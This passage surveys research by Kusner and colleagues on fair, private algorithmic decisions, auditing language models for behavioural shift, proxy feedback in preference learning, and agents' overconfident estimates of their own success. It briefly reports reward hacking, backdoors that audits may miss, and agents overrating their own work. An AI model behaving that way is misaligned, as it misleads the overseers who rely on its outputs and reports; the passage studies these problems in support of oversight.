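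Suppose that all arithmetic keeps only the last digit. A user whose attribute is 1 picks a random digit, say 7, for the regulator, and sends the modeller 1 − 7 = −6, which wraps round to 4. Neither digit alone reveals the attribute, but they add up to 11, whose last digit is 1. The real scheme does the same with 2^64 possible values. The regulator and the modeller then use secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating an agreed result from secret inputs without revealing them.

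The parties can do three things in this way:

- **Certification** checks whether a finished predictor is fair. The regulator learns the result and keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the predictor, from which it cannot reconstruct the predictor itself.
- **Training** produces a predictor that meets the fairness condition from the start.
- **Verification** lets someone who has, say, been refused a mortgage challenge the decision. The parties check the fingerprint of the modeller's predictor and confirm that the certified version gives the same answer.

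Verification is there to catch a modeller who gets one predictor certified and then uses another, but it works only if someone complains.

The fairness criterion was the p%-rule, a relaxed form of demographic parity that involves no causal model. It requires the lower of two groups' acceptance rates to be at least p per cent of the higher. If a bank accepts 30 per cent of one group and 24 per cent of the other, the ratio is 80 per cent. The algorithm enforced a substitute that is easier to optimise, a limit on the covariance between the protected attribute and the predictor's score. The certificate therefore shows that the predictor meets the covariance limit, but acceptance rates may still differ by more than intended.

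Kilbertus and colleagues used five real datasets, including credit records, police stops and the Florida defendants, with between 512 and 65,536 training examples. On a laptop, certification took less than a second on every dataset. Training took between 1 and 111 minutes, several orders of magnitude longer than it would have without encryption. To compare accuracy, they used unencrypted code that imitated the secure version's restricted arithmetic. Across the real datasets and a synthetic one, accuracy stayed within 4 per cent of a standard method's.

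The Florida records were the most difficult. They had seven protected attributes, one of which applied to only ten people in the training data. As the fairness limit tightened, the predictor tended to give everyone a negative prediction, which satisfies parity but is useless.

The privacy guarantee assumes that the modeller and regulator follow the protocol and do not collude, since they could recover every attribute by adding their two numbers. The modeller also sees the ordinary data and may be able to guess a person's race from it. Encrypting that data too would prevent this and would only double the computation, but the modeller could no longer explore it while designing the predictor.

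### Choosing who gets help

In *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (2019), Kusner, Russell and colleagues studied outcomes that depend partly on a decision and partly on the rest of society. For example, a university can make its admissions predictions satisfy a chosen definition of fairness, but it can't decide what its graduates will earn. The paper also allows for interference, in which the treatment of one person affects another.

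They illustrated the problem with two neighbours who have the same qualifications but different races. The government can pay for one of them to move to an area with better transport. The move lowers property prices in the old neighbourhood, which hurts whoever stays. Their annual incomes five years later would be:

| | Person 1's income | Person 2's income |
|---|---|---|
| **Person 1 gets the subsidy** | $100,000 | $10,000 |
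| **Person 2 gets the subsidy** | $60,000 | $50,000 |

The total is $110,000 either way, so a government that looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer one choice. Kusner and his co-authors added a limit on what they called counterfactual privilege. For every person i and every alternative race a′,

E[Y_i(a, z)] − E[Y_i(a′, z)] < τ,

where Y_i is the person's outcome, a is their actual race, z records who gets help, and τ is the largest advantage that race may give. Both averages are conditional on the person's recorded facts. The limit applies only to advantages, because a limit in both directions would also penalize people who would have done better as members of another race.

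In the paper's calculation, helping person 1 gives them a $90,000 advantage, the difference between the two incomes in the first row, while helping person 2 does not break the limit. But the formula changes a person's race, not the subsidy. Person 1 with a subsidy should therefore be compared with person 2 with a subsidy, which gives an advantage of $100,000 − $50,000 = $50,000. Without a subsidy, person 1's advantage is $60,000 − $10,000, which is also $50,000. The rule as written therefore favours neither choice. The mistake affects only the illustration, because the main experiment used the formula itself.

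That experiment used records of 345 public high schools in New York City, mostly from a federal civil rights survey. Kusner and colleagues imagined that the US Department of Education would pay for calculus teachers at 25 schools to raise the share of students who take college entrance exams. They fitted a model that predicted this share from a school's racial make-up, its number of counsellors, and the advanced classes offered there and nearby, because students can often take classes at a neighbouring school. For the counterfactuals, they imagined each school with only Black, only Hispanic or only white students.

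With no limit on privilege, 23 of the 25 grants went to majority-white schools. Under the strictest limit plotted, τ = 0.034, the grants went to majority-Hispanic and majority-Black schools. At the looser limit of τ = 0.097, more went to majority-white schools and fewer to majority-Hispanic ones. The exact allocation depends on how schools are described. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, labelled each school by its majority race alone, and all 25 unrestricted grants went to majority-white schools. No school received a teacher, so the benefits are the model's estimates from existing differences between schools.

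This method still treats race as a cause, which some philosophers reject. In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021), Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich returned to the New York schools with a method that uses race only to sort people into groups, then estimates what an intervention would do for each group. This avoids asking what would have happened had someone's race been different. The newer method aims to shrink the measured gap between groups, whereas the 2019 method maximizes the total benefit within a limit on privilege. However, users of the newer method must first decide that the gap is unfair.

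### The *Nature* comment

*The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, a 2020 comment by Loftus and Kusner in *Nature*, discussed an algorithm used across the United States that underestimated the health needs of Black patients. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, but care for Black patients had historically cost less because systemic racism had limited their access to treatment.

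Better prediction would not have solved this. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, but one can get only $7,000. A perfectly accurate forecast of costs would still rank that patient as healthier. A check on acceptance rates, like the one in "Blind Justice", might show that an algorithm selected fewer Black patients for extra care, but it could not show that using cost as the target was the cause.

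Loftus and Kusner wrote that most algorithms exploit crude correlations, which often result from social relationships or are chance patterns that will not recur. They called for models that account for the causal pathways behind discriminatory patterns in data, and argued that algorithms can correct for discrimination only after people uncover its true causes.

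## Experiments on language models and public statements about AI

In "Blind Justice", a regulator that had certified a bank's predictor could use a cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that the bank was still using it. That approach doesn't suit language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Developers often keep training a model after its release, and each update would change the fingerprint even if the model behaved as before. Kusner's recent work with researchers at UCL includes a test for changes in a model's behaviour, a theory of when cheap feedback helps train one, and a study of whether models can predict their own success.

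### Detecting a behavioural shift

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for behavioural shift, a change in the distribution of a model's outputs. The test is meant for two kinds of user. One is a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further) after it has passed safety tests, and wants to know whether anything unrelated to the update has changed. The other is a regulator that has certified a model and wants to check later versions, but can only send prompts and read the replies. Repeating the full safety evaluation after every update would be expensive.

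The auditor needs a scoring function that gives each reply a number from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is. The auditor then sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and compares the scores. Richter and colleagues set this up as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. A small neural network, trained on the scores so far, supplies a function φ that tends to be higher for the original model's scores than for the current model's. Its values stay between −½ and ½. For each new prompt, the auditor multiplies the wealth by

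[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε,

where b is the original model's score, b′ is the current model's score, and ε is the tolerance, the largest difference the auditor will accept. The auditor raises the alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

If the true difference is at most ε, then φ(b) − φ(b′) is also at most ε on average, because the auditor chooses φ before seeing the new scores. The average multiplier is therefore at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. A gambler who can only make fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20. This limit on false alarms holds however often the auditor looks at the results, so the auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

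Repeating an ordinary statistical test increases the chance of a false alarm. Richter and colleagues compared their method with one such test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, by running both after every batch of 25 prompts on models that had not changed. The ordinary test gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs on two of the three models. The new test gave one false alarm on one model and none on the others. These counts are too small to show that either method is better, so the argument for the new test depends on the proof.

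In a hypothetical case where 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) equals 1.05 on every prompt, the wealth passes 20 after 62 prompts if the tolerance ε is 0, and after 105 if ε is 0.02. If ε is 0.05, the wealth shrinks and the alarm never sounds.

### The toxicity and translation studies

Richter and colleagues first tried the test, with its tolerance set to zero, on three small open models: Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-1.1-7b. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 unsafe replies and saved ten versions along the way. They gave the models prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and scored the replies with Perspective API, a tool that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic.

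Each run used up to 2,000 prompts, with 48 runs per version. The test detected even the least-changed versions of Llama3 in almost 80 per cent of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent with up to 4,000 prompts.

Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3 on five bundles of ordinary tasks, such as translation and classification, and average toxicity rose. A model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences became more toxic than a version tuned to refuse fewer requests. For a strict tolerance, they used 0.0038, the difference that appeared when they changed only Llama3's sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words. In 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five models every time at low tolerances.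 It detected them less often at higher tolerances, as it should.

The guarantee is exact for a given tolerance ε, but an auditor may not know how large a change that ε allows. The tolerance limits the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could find, and the auditor has to estimate that gap from samples. For heavily fine-tuned versions of Llama3, the estimate kept rising as the network received more data, until the prompts ran out.

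For translation, Richter and colleagues compared Llama3-8B with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, on English paired with French or Spanish. They set the tolerance at about 0.0072, the difference made by adding worked examples to Llama3's prompts. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with a reference translation, Llama3 averaged 0.168 without examples and 0.177 with them, while Aya averaged 0.297. The test detected the difference between the two models in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

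The test detected nothing when the researchers repeated the study with two larger models, Llama3-70B and Aya-23-35B. Worked examples raised the larger Llama3's score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the same rule produced a tolerance more than eight times as large. Aya scored 0.123, more than 50% higher than Llama3 without examples, but the test did not flag the difference in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The test can therefore miss a large change if the auditor sets a high tolerance.

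Both Aya's better translations and the fine-tuned models' toxic replies set off the alarm, so an alarm does not show whether a model has become better or worse. It also does not identify the cause, the prompts responsible or how much harm the change might do. Richter and colleagues proposed the test as a screening tool, to show when a full evaluation is worthwhile. They warned that it may miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. The test also depends on the scoring function, and nobody yet has a reliable one for deception or deliberately poor performance. A rough substitute that correlates with the behaviour of interest may still reveal a change, but something else it measures could also set off the alarm.

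### Learning from imperfect feedback

Rough substitutes for a goal also cause problems in training. Developers commonly show people two replies to a prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. But people tend to prefer longer answers even when these are less informative, so models learn to be long-winded. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model does well on a proxy for the goal but badly on the goal itself. Expert judgements are a better guide, but they are scarce. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which plentiful proxy feedback reduces the number of expert judgements a model needs.

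Their example has an experienced doctor, whose advice is the goal, and student doctors, whose advice is the proxy. "Advice" here means the probabilities of all the replies a doctor might give. The proxy provably helps if four conditions hold:

1. The student gives two patients the same advice if and only if the expert would also give those two the same advice, though the student's advice may be wrong.
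2. Any advice the expert gives is advice the student would give to some patient.
3. A short list of numbers is enough to describe all the advice that either of them gives.
4. When the student gives two patients similar advice, the expert's advice to them is similar too, within a fixed factor.

Under these conditions, the student sorts patients correctly and merely attaches the wrong advice to some groups. Training can then have two stages. Developers first use the proxy data to train an encoder, which reduces a prompt to a few numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into a reply. They then freeze both and use the expert data to train only a small adapter between them:

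reply = decoder(adapter(encoder(prompt))).

The number of expert comparisons that guarantees a good result grows roughly as (C/η)^D, where η is the acceptable error, D is the length of the list in condition 3, and C depends mainly on how sharply the replies can change. Without proxy data, the exponent is D′, the much larger number of dimensions in a general-purpose representation of prompts. If C/η were 10, D = 3 would give 1,000 and D′ = 20 would give 10^20.

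That gap may be smaller than calculated, because both formulas give a sufficient number of comparisons and a model trained without proxy data might need fewer. The calculation also assumes that the first stage has learned the encoder and decoder perfectly.

The requirement that students and experts sort patients in the same way is also hard to meet. In the paper's example, a patient has headaches on waking. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the expert orders a blood test because a headache after lying down could be serious. The requirement is not met if the student would also prescribe painkillers for an afternoon headache but the expert would not order a blood test for one. The encoder may then treat the two cases as identical, in which case no adapter could separate them.

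Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that crowd workers without medical training would probably not meet the conditions, and suggested using the conditions to decide whom to recruit as raters. Their poster at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning included a small artificial example that does meet the conditions, in which the proxy ranks three possible answers in the same order as the expert, but less decisively. The December 2024 version of the paper had no experiments, though Zhu and colleagues wrote that they were working on some.

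### Overconfident agents

Checking finished work also takes expert time, and more of it as people hand whole tasks to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. If agents could predict their own failures, people would know which results to check. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this on 100 programming tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files.

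Three models attempted the tasks: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the task, this agent could read the problem and the existing code but not run anything. During the task, it reviewed the work so far at three points. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change). In another version of the final review, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before estimating.

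| Average, per cent | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Estimate before the task | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| Estimate after the task | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |

All three models were overconfident, predicting success more often than it occurred. After the task, Gemini's average estimate was 77 per cent against an actual success rate of 22 per cent, a gap of 55 points. Before the task, the gap was 77 points.

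Inflated estimates could still be useful if they were higher for successes than for failures, because a person could then check the lowest-rated work first. Kaddour and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For estimates made before the task, it was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. For estimates made afterwards, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, even though the agent had more information by then.

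Kaddour and colleagues suggested that a plausible-looking patch distracts the agent from the task's difficulty. But none of the three differences is statistically significant, and each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For Claude, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the task and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. There is no sign that seeing the finished patch helped, but the results are too imprecise to show that it hurt.

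The agents' estimates of their chances of success fell as they worked. Claude's average estimate was 58 per cent a quarter of the way through and 17 per cent at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate. Kaddour and colleagues called this "cold feet" and found that estimates fell by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. Gemini's estimates, however, became somewhat more informative, rising from 0.49 to 0.64 on the same statistic.

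Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by up to 15 points. Across the three models, the share of failed tasks with an estimate of 70 per cent or more fell from 72 to 45 per cent. In one case, a patch that added a field to a search failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 per cent chance of success, but the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that the results would still leave the field out, and gave it 25 per cent. Bug-hunting reviews cost about $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

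The new instruction lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, which made them less inflated but no more informative. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates with a formula corrected the inflation far better than the instruction did. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, but neither difference was significant.

The paper describes looking for bugs as the best-calibrated method, meaning that its estimates came closest to actual success rates. However, its results show that two of the models were better calibrated partway through the task. GPT's average calibration error was 0.19 at the three-quarter mark, compared with 0.30 after looking for bugs, and Claude's was 0.19 at the halfway mark, compared with 0.24. Those lower errors probably reflect average estimates falling towards the true success rate, since the estimates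 barely separated successes from failures.

Kaddour and colleagues also tested on 25 tasks whether models favour their own work. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both gave higher ratings to the model that succeeded more often, so self-preference does not explain the overconfidence.

The study dates from February 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so its success rates and gaps may not hold for those models. It covered only programming, where tests can show whether a solution works.

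### Public statements

While at UCL, Kusner said his research focused on "aligned AI", a term he used broadly to include preserving privacy, measuring fairness, regulating how people use models, and providing guarantees for when data change. On his current home page, he gives his interests as the theoretical foundations of machine learning in society.

He was also a panellist in Babel PR's webinar *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, with Jane Finlayson-Brown, a technology lawyer at Allen & Overy, and Simon Coughlin, a public relations specialist. The panel discussed what the draft law could mean for consumers, businesses and technology companies, at a time when observers expected the European Parliament to vote on it by the end of March 2023. Digital Communicators Podcast's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* is a recording of the discussion. The published summaries attribute no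 opinion to Kusner, and on his home page he takes no position on AI regulation, a pause in development or catastrophic risk.

He has taken positions jointly with co-authors, as in the *Nature* comment with Loftus. In the study of agents, Kaddour and colleagues, including Kusner, argued that people should not rely naively on agents' assessments of their own work and should keep human oversight, particularly of high-stakes decisions. They added that prompting agents to look for bugs improves the agents' estimates but does not justify removing that oversight.
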